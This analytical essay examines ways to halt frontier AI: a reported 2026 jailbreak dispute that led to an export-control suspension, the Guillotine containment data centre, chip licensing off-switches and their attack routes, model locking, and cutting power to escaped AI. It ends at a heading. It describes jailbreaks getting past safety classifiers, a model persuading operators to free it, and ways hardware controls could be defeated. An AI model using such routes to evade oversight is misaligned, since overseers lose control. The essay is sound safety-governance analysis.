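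The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. If users could get past the classifiers, they would have a model that Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws.

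David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, gave the government's side in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that Sacks likened to making a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Sacks also wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return to general release as soon as possible (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

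Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had given it only verbal evidence and hadn't explained the concern in any detail in the letter. Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities and which no tester had yet found for Fable 5. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind.

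By 30 June, Anthropic had studied Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and it now acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is closer to what Sacks had described, but still far from a weapon. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

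That comparison is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't show what the same technique would have produced against harder targets, where Fable 5's greater ability would matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos-class models, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the report. The government could have settled the matter by publishing its own assessment, but it hasn't. Anthropic also reports that researchers from CAISI, the body to which Kessler attributed the government's risk assessments, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they are right about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to be recalled.

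A better defence of the order depends on what officials knew at the time. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export attorney, argues that if officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners access to hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access before examining the technical evidence. A halt is much easier to reverse than the leak of an exploit. This would justify a halt of a few days, but it is less convincing for one of 18 days, since Anthropic could test the report's findings against models that were already on sale. Work on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, presumably took some of that time.

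The order may have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that controls on the models could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic away from the system they needed to fix. The second letter restored those employees' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

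When a person in Toronto queries a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department's authority to issue its order depends largely on whether this counts as an export.

US export law also covers some transfers inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the US, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule was written with things like blueprints and source code in mind. An Anthropic engineer from France who works directly with the weights would fit it well, but a French customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights, the model's design or its code.

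Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person. The military intelligence regulation does not obviously apply to, for example, a Canadian who writes software for lawyers.

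BIS's past advisory opinions are awkward for the government. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access.

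The government could respond that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a foreign company can copy some of the model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparing models with ordinary programs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the finished version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the finished version. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make a finished program a controlled release, it is not clear why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

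Rozenshtein suggested another legal argument before the letter became public. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, some of which are tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit that Fable 5 wrote for a foreign user might then be an export even though the model never moved. This argument seems more promising, but it fits the letter poorly because the letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer. To justify blocking every answer in advance, including recipes and homework, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous ones. The legal case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

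Lawyers disagreed about the order, though more doubted it than defended it. Centre Law Group called the government's case persuasive. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but unsettled, and according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, it was a considerable stretch to treat a model's replies as a release of its technology. Legion asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop.

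The government still has this power in practice. Kessler told the hearing that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release. OpenAI had already accepted a milder restriction in late June, when it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

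### What foreign customers learned about dependence

Foreign companies that used Fable 5 lost the model because of a letter they had not seen, from a government to which they could not easily appeal. They had broken no rule and had no part in the dispute over the jailbreak. American organisations were the first to regain access. From late June, a Canadian employed by a company on Lutnick's list could use Mythos 5 again, while a Canadian company with the same needs was still waiting for access.

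The analyst David Linthicum told Fortune four days after the order that he expected some foreign customers to gradually switch to domestic models. He said China has such models but Europe has no real equivalent. There is little public evidence that this shift happened. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. Customers clearly did not leave en masse, but the published total isn't broken down by country, so it could hide some losses abroad.

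The usual precautions against outages would not have helped these customers much. A company that could reach Fable 5 through both Anthropic and Amazon lost both routes on the same night, because the order applied to the model, not the platform. Falling back to Opus 4.8 worked only because the letter happened not to name it. A second American supplier would protect a foreign customer against a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, but not against a rule covering all advanced American models. The customer would be safer running an open-weight model on its own machines, as PayPal does for some of its work, but would have to accept worse results on any task where that model is weaker than Fable 5.

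## A data-centre design in which seven administrators vote on shutdown

In June 2026, one official's signature led Anthropic to halt two models for everyone. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a data centre in which seven administrators would share such decisions. Nobody has built the design, which is meant to contain a dangerous future model, including one that tries to persuade its operators to release it. Supervising software called a hypervisor controls everything that enters or leaves the model, and a detector monitors it for misbehaviour. The administrators work at a control console, a separate machine with its own wiring to the processors that run the hypervisor.

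### Six levels of isolation

| Level | What happens | Queries | Machine's memory | What a return to service needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | Normal service under supervision | Answered | Kept | Nothing |
| 2. Probation | Limits on inputs or outputs, extra logging, or both | Answered within the limits | Kept | Lifting the limits |
| 3. Severed | The model loses every connection, but its processors stay on | Stop | Kept | Restoring the connections |
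| 4. Offline | All processors lose power, and the network and power cables disconnect | Stop | Lost | Reconnecting the cables, restarting the machines and reloading the model |
| 5. Decapitation | As offline, but with physical damage to the cables | Stop | Lost | New cables, then the same steps as for offline |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the equipment around them | Stop | Lost | New machines and a copy of the weights from elsewhere |

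Clients lose the model at level 3 and cannot tell from their error messages whether it is at level 3 or level 6, but the difference matters to the operator. Level 4 cuts the power, which blanks ordinary memory and destroys in-flight requests and the working memory of every conversation, although weights saved on disk survive. At level 3, investigators can still read the model's memory or give the model simulated inputs to see how it reacts. Level 3 is therefore the better response to an ambiguous alarm, as long as the operator still trusts the hypervisor, which does the severing.

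Restarting after a power cut can take far longer than the cut itself. On 26 February 2026, a short circuit briefly interrupted power to some machines in one region of the AI cloud company Nebius. The machines rebooted within four minutes, but Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) reports that most of the effects on customers ended only after about 11 hours, and the rest after 22. The control software could not keep up with so many virtual machines restarting at once, and outdated records of which machine was using which disk prevented some from starting at all.

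Damaging the cables at level 5 stops the model no more completely than disconnecting them at level 4, but it is harder to reverse. An intruder who had captured the control console might be able to reconnect disconnected cables, whereas somebody has to bring new cables to the building to replace damaged ones.

### Three votes to tighten, five to loosen

Any three of the seven administrators can move the system to a stricter level. Moving it to a looser one takes five, who approve the change through a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys. The hypervisor can tighten restrictions without a vote but cannot loosen them.

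When *k* of *n* people must agree to an action, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing or being unreachable. Three of the seven administrators can force a halt, even if they are corrupt or mistaken, so blocking one takes five. A model that had won over three administrators could get itself halted, but it would need five to block a halt or loosen its restrictions.

The three administrators who halt a model can keep it halted indefinitely, because a restart needs five votes and only four administrators remain. A US Air Force missile crew has less power to obstruct. According to Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, launching a Minuteman missile takes votes from two crews, but several crews together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. Guillotine has no such override for restarts. This is reasonable if the model is dangerous, but harsh on clients if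 the three administrators are wrong.

The rule also requires the same number of votes for all the stricter levels, so three administrators can order the flooding of the building as well as extra logging. Requiring at least five votes for levels 5 and 6 would be safer. Unless level 4 has failed, the model has already stopped by then, so there is time to reach more administrators.

### The chance of reaching a quorum

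Suppose an alarm comes at night. Each administrator answers in time with probability one half, independently of the others, and everyone who answers agrees on what to do. There are 2⁷ = 128 equally likely combinations of people who answer and people who don't. Fewer than three answer in 29 of these (one combination with nobody, seven with one person and 21 with two), so the probability of a successful halt is

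(128 − 29) / 128 = 99 / 128 = 0.77.

At least five administrators answer in 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 of the 128 combinations, so a restart succeeds with probability 29/128, or 23%. If each administrator answers with probability 0.9 instead, a halt succeeds with probability 99.98% and a restart with probability 97.4%.

One half may not be a pessimistic assumption. Mickens and colleagues do not say whether administrators can vote from home. If they have to be at the console, keeping three people there around the clock takes 3 × 168 = 504 hours a week, or 72 hours for each of the seven. On 40-hour weeks, an average of 1.7 administrators would be present. Either they vote remotely, which gives an impostor another way in, or at times too few are present to vote and a halt depends on the hypervisor.

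A voting rule must also prevent needless halts. The table compares Guillotine's rule with three others, assuming that each administrator independently has a 5% chance of wrongly voting to halt in a false alarm and a 50% chance of answering in a real emergency.

| Votes needed to halt | Halt succeeds in a real emergency | Needless halt in a false alarm | People who can force a halt | People needed to prevent one |
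|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single key holder's | 50% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| One of seven | 99% | 30% | 1 | 7 |
| Three of seven | 77% | 0.4% | 3 | 5 |
| Five of seven | 23% | 0.0006% | 5 | 3 |

Guillotine's rule is better than a single key holder on both counts. Whether three votes are better than five or one depends on how much worse a missed halt is than a needless one. Suppose there are 1,000 false alarms for every real emergency. Compared with a five-vote rule, a three-vote rule causes about 3.75 more needless halts per emergency and raises the chance of stopping the emergency by 55 percentage points. It is worth adopting if a missed halt costs at least

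3.75 / 0.547 = 6.9

times as much as a needless one. Letting any one administrator halt the model would cause another 298 needless halts and add only 22 points, so a missed halt would have to be about 1,360 times as costly.

Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine for threats to humanity's existence, which would easily exceed that ratio. On their premises, requiring one vote to halt might be better than requiring three. In practice, though, three may be better because an operator who suffered hundreds of needless halts would probably disconnect the switch.

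Those halts would be expensive. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 57% of data-centre operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put their latest impactful outage above $1 million. Guillotine's clients would bear some of the cost of a false alarm, but they have no vote. Mickens and colleagues accept that the design makes a model more expensive for its owner to run, and suggest rewarding owners with reduced legal liability if they follow best practice and the model still causes harm. Reduced liability would not help a client whose service stopped by mistake.

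### A missed heartbeat

The control console and the hypervisor's processors exchange regular heartbeats. If either side fails to receive one, the system goes offline. As with AIGovTool's enclave, cutting the connection to the people in charge halts the system without any administrator having to act.

Guillotine's description doesn't give the interval between heartbeats or say how many must be missed before the system goes offline. If each side sent a heartbeat every second and one in a million got lost, about 63 would be lost a year. If a single loss were enough, the system would go offline more than once a week. Each halt would wipe the machine's memory, and reversing it would take five votes. If each of the seven administrators had a 50% chance of answering a call, it would take 4.4 calls on average to get five of them at once.

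Waiting for three missed heartbeats in a row would add a two-second delay but prevent nearly all of these halts, provided the losses were independent. A loose cable could still cause hundreds of losses in a row. It might also help to treat a silent hypervisor differently from a silent console. A silent hypervisor may be compromised, so cutting its power makes sense. But if the console goes silent while the hypervisor is working properly, the hypervisor could sever the model first and cut the power only if the silence lasted, which would preserve the memory during a short fault.

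### Key holders who could not meet

The internet's root key is a well-tested example of dividing control among seven people. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and it uses digital signatures to show that its answers are genuine. The root key is the starting point for checking those signatures. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, keeps the key in two guarded American facilities and uses it at a signing ceremony about four times a year.

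IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) has the same two thresholds as Guillotine. It takes three of seven officers to activate the key, and five of seven holders of recovery shares to rebuild the key that protects its backups. The policy requires these people to come from separate organisations with no ties to the bodies that run the root. Guillotine does not, and if one company employed all seven administrators, its chief executive might in effect control every vote.

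IANA's thresholds have a different purpose, because its officers meet to keep a service running. The signatures expire, so the service eventually fails if a quorum is missed. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that in the first ten years, staff solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. In February 2020, the lock on a safe jammed. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days while staff worried that the officers would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late.

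The pandemic was a more serious test. At the end of March, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that IANA did not have high confidence of reaching its normal quorums. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that ICANN's board had warned of this risk if too few people could meet. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to staff in Los Angeles and took part in the April ceremony remotely. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year.

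The officers lived far apart to make collusion difficult, and Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in such a crisis. The solution gave four credentials, one more than the minimum, to employees of a single organisation. The system is supposed to prevent that concentration of control, so IANA compensated by streaming the ceremony and letting the absent officers interrupt.

The same crisis also kept several people away at once, which the quorum calculation above assumes can't happen. With seven administrators who each answer 90% of the time, a vote to halt fails about once in 5,700 attempts. If all seven depend on one telephone network that is down 1% of the time, it fails about once in 98 attempts, and adding more administrators on the same network would hardly help.

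IANA's procedures would also be far too slow for an emergency halt. IANA must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and its *Trusted Community Representative Roles* expects emergency ceremonies about 48 to 72 hours after the announcement. That delay might be tolerable for restarting a model after a serious incident. Two of IANA's precautions would transfer well to Guillotine, though. IANA tries to have at least four officers at each ceremony, according to its *Key Ceremony Roles*, and the holders of recovery shares must prove every year that they still have them.

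Requiring everyone's agreement is riskier. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that the International Association for Cryptologic Research voided an election in 2025 because decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees, and one had lost theirs. The association then moved to a two-of-three rule, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, the new rule cuts the chance of failure from about 3% to 0.03%.

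Vault, a program that stores passwords and encryption keys, already makes stopping easier than restarting. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* explains that one operator with full privileges can seal a Vault server as soon as somebody detects an intrusion, but by default several people must combine their shares of a key to unseal it. They must do this separately for every server, which is laborious, so HashiCorp also offers automatic unsealing and recommends it for most users. With that option on, a sealed server unseals itself when it restarts, without anyone's approval. After enough accidental halts, the operator of a Guillotine data centre might be tempted to add a similar shortcut, which would defeat the five-vote rule.

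### Emergency stops in industry

Industrial plants often let instruments vote on an emergency stop. A common arrangement has three sensors or controllers and stops the machinery when two of them detect danger. If each misses a real danger with a small probability *q*, the trio misses it with a probability of about 3*q*². With *q* at 1%, a single instrument misses one danger in 100 and the trio about one in 3,300. A pair in which either instrument can trigger the stop would miss only *q*², but would stop for every false alarm from either one. InstrumentationTools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* puts the trio's rate of false stops at three times that of a pair that must agree.

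These figures also hold only if failures are independent. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that stopped despite two-out-of-three voting. The logs recorded fire alarms, gas alarms and emergency buttons all activating together, but there was no emergency. Guillotine's seven administrators could be similarly misled, since they would presumably all see the output of one detector.

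NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* counts 774 rapid shutdowns at American nuclear reactors since 2011. Automatic systems triggered 460 of them and operators triggered 314. Over the last five years, reactors took about 11 days on average to return to full power. The count doesn't separate needless shutdowns from justified ones, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of false alarms.

Some figures on false alarms come from data centres, many of which have an emergency power-off button that cuts the electricity to the whole room. Miller (2007) reports in *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* that one maker of backup power systems traced 13% of its systems' failures over 18 months to these buttons. Another maker blamed them for 26% of the failures due to human error. At one large financial institution, a delivery person trying to open a door pressed the red button instead of the grey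 one. Both percentages are old. They are also shares of recorded failures, so they don't show how often a given button goes off by mistake.

Some people press the button on purpose. In April 2007 a contractor angry with his employer broke the glass over one at California's grid operator. This cut the operator's communication with the electricity market for about two hours, according to UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007). A three-vote rule would have stopped both the contractor and the delivery person. The button is designed to work with one press because such a rule would also delay a firefighter who needs the power off before entering a burning room.

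On 6 August 2026, a Cologix data centre lost power for 55 minutes because of an old emergency power-off line that ran to an electrical room controlled by the landlord. Somebody working on the building's wiring had touched a panel there and completed the circuit. Cologix found the cause only the next morning (Cologix, 2026). Its customers lost service, including some in other buildings whose connections ran through the site, although neither they nor Cologix had made the mistake. Cologix then disconnected the line, so that it alone controls the emergency power-off. Another accidental shutdown is now less likely, but the landlord can no longer use that line to stop the machines in a real emergency.

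## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

Guillotine's administrators could stop the machines in one specially built data centre. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a switch inside the chips, which would work wherever they ended up, even if they were smuggled. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would do an essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop working without a recent licence from an outside authoriser.

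Petrie prefers licences to a remote "off" command because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. AIGovTool's enclave works on the same principle.

### From random number to empty allowance

Each block goes through the same cycle on its own:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and does no work. It generates a long random number, known as a nonce.
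2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them out, probably through the chip's owner, to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a private key that never leaves its premises. The signed reply is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature using the matching public key, which is built into its circuits, and checks that the licence is for its current nonce.
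5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops until it accepts another licence.

Suppose a smuggler records Monday's licence and plays it back on Tuesday. The block has generated a new nonce since then, and Monday's signature fits only the old one, so the block rejects it. The trick could work only if a nonce happened to repeat. A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and Petrie assumes that the authoriser issues 36 trillion licences over five years, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is

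36 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

(Petrie's listed inputs are a million chips, a thousand blocks on each and two licences per block per day. These give 3.6 trillion licences, which makes a repeat even less likely.)

The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so a licence that lasts a day on a busy chip would last ten days on one working at a tenth of the rate. An owner can keep unused allowance only while the power stays on, because the count resets to zero at every restart.

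### Size, cost and what nobody has built

Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Petrie does not estimate the cost. The silicon may cost less than fitting the blocks into an already crowded chip and running the signing service. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, the authoriser would have to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers would have to sign the licences, although officials could still decide who gets them. The signing key would be in constant use, unlike the internet's root key, which IANA can leave in a safe between ceremonies.

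The paper does not describe a working circuit. Leading chip designers would have to adopt the blocks, and outsiders would have to investigate the design, the factory and how keys are handled before trusting them. Petrie estimates that sending out the nonces takes about 10 kilobytes of data, which might worry operators of data centres that deliberately have no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security takes years to develop and that buyers who want such features must approach chipmakers while a chip's architecture can still be changed.

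### Attacking thousands of blocks at once

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret private project with perhaps a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Defending against a state with physical access to the chips is harder, and Petrie treats it as an ambition.

Several of the attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026 worked by extracting a secret key from the hardware. Petrie's main design keeps only a public key on the chip, so there is nothing to extract. The attacker has to get past the blocks themselves without damaging the logic around them. Suppose a sudden change in voltage makes a block skip its check 99.9% of the time. If the blocks respond independently, all 10,000 skip it at once with probability

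0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about once in 22,000 attempts.

However, if a design flaw made one block accept a forged licence, every identical block would accept it too. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 bits that the block picks at random. Five years of roughly monthly licences would reveal at most half of the secret. An attacker who had recorded them all would still need about 2²⁵ guesses, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

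The paper also considers attackers who edit the circuits with an ion beam, run only calculations that avoid the blocks, or add a backdoor at the factory. It proposes putting the security transistors right beside the logic they control, auditing the layout for unguarded paths, and taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

Having so many blocks also creates a risk for honest owners. If a chip needs all 10,000 blocks to calculate correctly, and each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to renew each day, about 1% of chips would fail every day. Owners would have to request licences early enough to retry a failed renewal.

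### One refused licence in a shared cluster

A security block checks for a licence regardless of which model the chip is running, so refusing the licence stops the chip and every model on it, whoever owns the weights. Even PayPal's private copies of open-weight models would stop if PayPal lost its chip licences. AIGovTool's custodian, by contrast, can stop only the model it supplied.

Suppose a cloud company has three servers with eight chips each. Servers 1 and 2 each run a copy of a commercial model in an enclave, and a bank and a law firm share the two copies. On server 3, a hospital runs its own scan-reading model on four chips, and a university runs weather forecasts on the other four. Each program needs all of its chips to run.

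| Action | Bank and law firm | Hospital | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authoriser refuses one chip in server 1 | Keep service, with half the capacity | Keeps service | Keeps service |
| The authoriser refuses one of the hospital's chips | Keep service | Loses service | Keeps service |
| The authoriser refuses all of server 3 | Keep service | Loses service | Loses service |
| The authoriser refuses the whole site | Lose service | Loses service | Loses service |
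| The commercial model's custodian refuses both enclaves | Lose service | Keeps service | Keeps service |

If the authoriser wants to stop the commercial model, perhaps because a criminal is using it, refusing a licence to one chip achieves little. Refusing licences to servers 1 and 2 would work only until the cloud company moved the model to server 3. Because the licences don't identify the model, the authoriser might have to refuse the whole site, and the hospital and university would then lose service because of an unrelated customer.

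Clients might not lose service immediately when a new licence fails to arrive. If each licence covers a day's work at full speed, a busy commercial model stops within a day, but a hospital's chips could last ten days if they are idle 90% of the time. A criminal who used the chips as lightly would get the same extra time. The cloud company knows when a licence hasn't arrived, so it can warn clients and finish in-flight requests before the current one runs out.

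The broad switch is more useful against stolen weights, because a thief who has extracted a model from its enclave no longer needs the custodian's approval but still needs working chips. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular weights or approved workloads, which would narrow the switch to something like the custodian's. *WADJET* (2026) reports experiments on the related idea of authorising whole jobs on FPGAs (chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture).

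### Who would hold the signing key

Petrie leaves open who would issue the licences, but mentions national regulators and groups of countries with an international agreement as candidates. A chip maker would be the simplest choice technically, since it builds the public key into the chip. But *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from NVIDIA, the largest chip maker, states that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches.

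A government that held the key for signing chip licences could stop chips abroad without anyone's help by refusing to sign new ones. Foreign companies would then lose the use of their own models as well as American ones. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department needed Anthropic and the cloud companies to carry out its order, which covered only two models. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the Future of Life Institute asked the US government in 2025 to require continuing licences for chips that power a defined category of advanced models.

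Several states could share the key so that a quorum must cooperate to sign. No single government could then switch off its rivals' chips, although enough members could still do so by refusing together to sign, as with Guillotine's administrators. Alternatively, each state could have its own public key in some of the blocks on every chip. Any one state could then stop all the chips, which might appeal to governments that fear a dangerous model more than they fear each other.

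### Locking a model instead of a chip

States could also share control of individual models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls meant to prevent anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Under one of these controls, model locking, chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer could train and test the model but could not deploy it elsewhere without a decryption key from an oversight body, which might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators. Under a multiparty scheme, several such bodies would have to release the key together.

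In the shared cluster, an oversight body could refuse to unlock the commercial model without affecting the hospital or university. But withholding the key doesn't stop servers that are already running, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's enclave design. A shared key makes it easier to agree on a halt before deployment, because the states only have to do nothing. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that locking doesn't prevent the developer from misusing the model internally.

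They estimate that model locking needs one to five years of research and, like other hardware controls, a change to the chips. A weaker form of chip licensing could come sooner, using firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions. The firmware would count the chip's calculations and require a new licence once they reached a set limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues think this could be ready within a year and work on existing chips, but they rate its tamper resistance as low. Intel already sells server processors with features that firmware can activate later.

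### Stolen keys and missing licences

NVIDIA calls kill switches a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could disable American chips in large numbers, which could endanger lives where hospitals or infrastructure have no backup.

This criticism combines two different dangers. A thief with the private key could issue unlimited licences and keep chips running when they should have stopped. Petrie's design has no "off" command for a hacker to steal, so an attacker who wanted to shut down chips that should be running would have to destroy the keys or block the signing service until the allowances ran out.

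To address theft of the private key, Petrie proposes dividing it among several parties, keeping it in tamper-resistant hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The last measure matters because nobody can replace a public key that is built into the circuit, so if the matching private key leaks, every chip in the batch stays unlocked permanently. Separate keys would complicate production, though, because each batch would need a different circuit pattern.

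Petrie proposes storing backup keys in several places in case keys are lost, although each backup could also be stolen. Petrie also proposes licences that last for days in case the network fails, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a last resort. Longer licences delay a deliberate halt, as they do for an enclave.

They also give no protection after a power cut. Every block restarts with an allowance of zero, so a data centre that loses power for a minute needs new licences for all its chips before it can work again. If a storm cuts both the electricity and the network, restoring the electricity won't be enough. Petrie doesn't discuss this case. A small emergency allowance at startup would help, but a smuggler could collect it repeatedly by restarting the chip.

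### Political use

Nvidia compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Foreign customers have the most reason to worry about such a switch. *Nvidia's response to China* (heise online) reports that China's internet regulator accused the company of hiding kill switches and tracking functions in its chips, which Nvidia denied. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects that mandatory security mechanisms would lead some countries to buy from other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

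It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher found a serious flaw a year later, and only one commercial phone used the chip. Petrie's blocks would not give anyone access to a customer's data, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about sales than about privacy.

The proposers reply that no single country needs to be in charge. Gomes suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN check compliance, and that a chip that misses a check-in should at first lose some capabilities but keep running. This would limit the harm if a licence were refused abusively, but it would also make a justified refusal less effective. A quorum of states is the better safeguard against political use, provided the members are not all allies.

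### Years of older chips

Petrie accepts that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace the old ones. Gomes replies that a rule covering only new production can still work, as the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals did. Growth in the industry also reduces older chips' share of computing power. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, older chips would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after 30.

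The shrinking share of older chips is reassuring about the training of ever-larger models, which needs ever more chips, but much less so about stopping an existing model. One copy may need only tens of chips, and there would still be millions of older ones. Anyone with the weights could run the model on those chips for as long as they lasted.

### Bills that track chips

American legislation since Petrie's proposal has focused on finding smuggled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The bill would require exporters to add safeguards, which might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

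The Senate's 2025 version went further and called for a study of ways to modify the functioning of illegally acquired chips. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor offered a more cautious version as an addition to the annual defence bill, though its wording doesn't forbid kill switches. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, specifies that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch", or to apply the rules to chips in the United States. Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act in early December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

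Nvidia has accepted some tracking of its chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool and will send inspectors to their sites. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the requirement covers only certain providers. The tool tracks where chips are but does not stop them from running without a fresh licence.

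## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

Chips that need a fresh licence are years away, but every data centre already depends on electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, examines whether US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control by cutting its power. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law, and it proposes no remedy.

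### Six rungs, with the grid last

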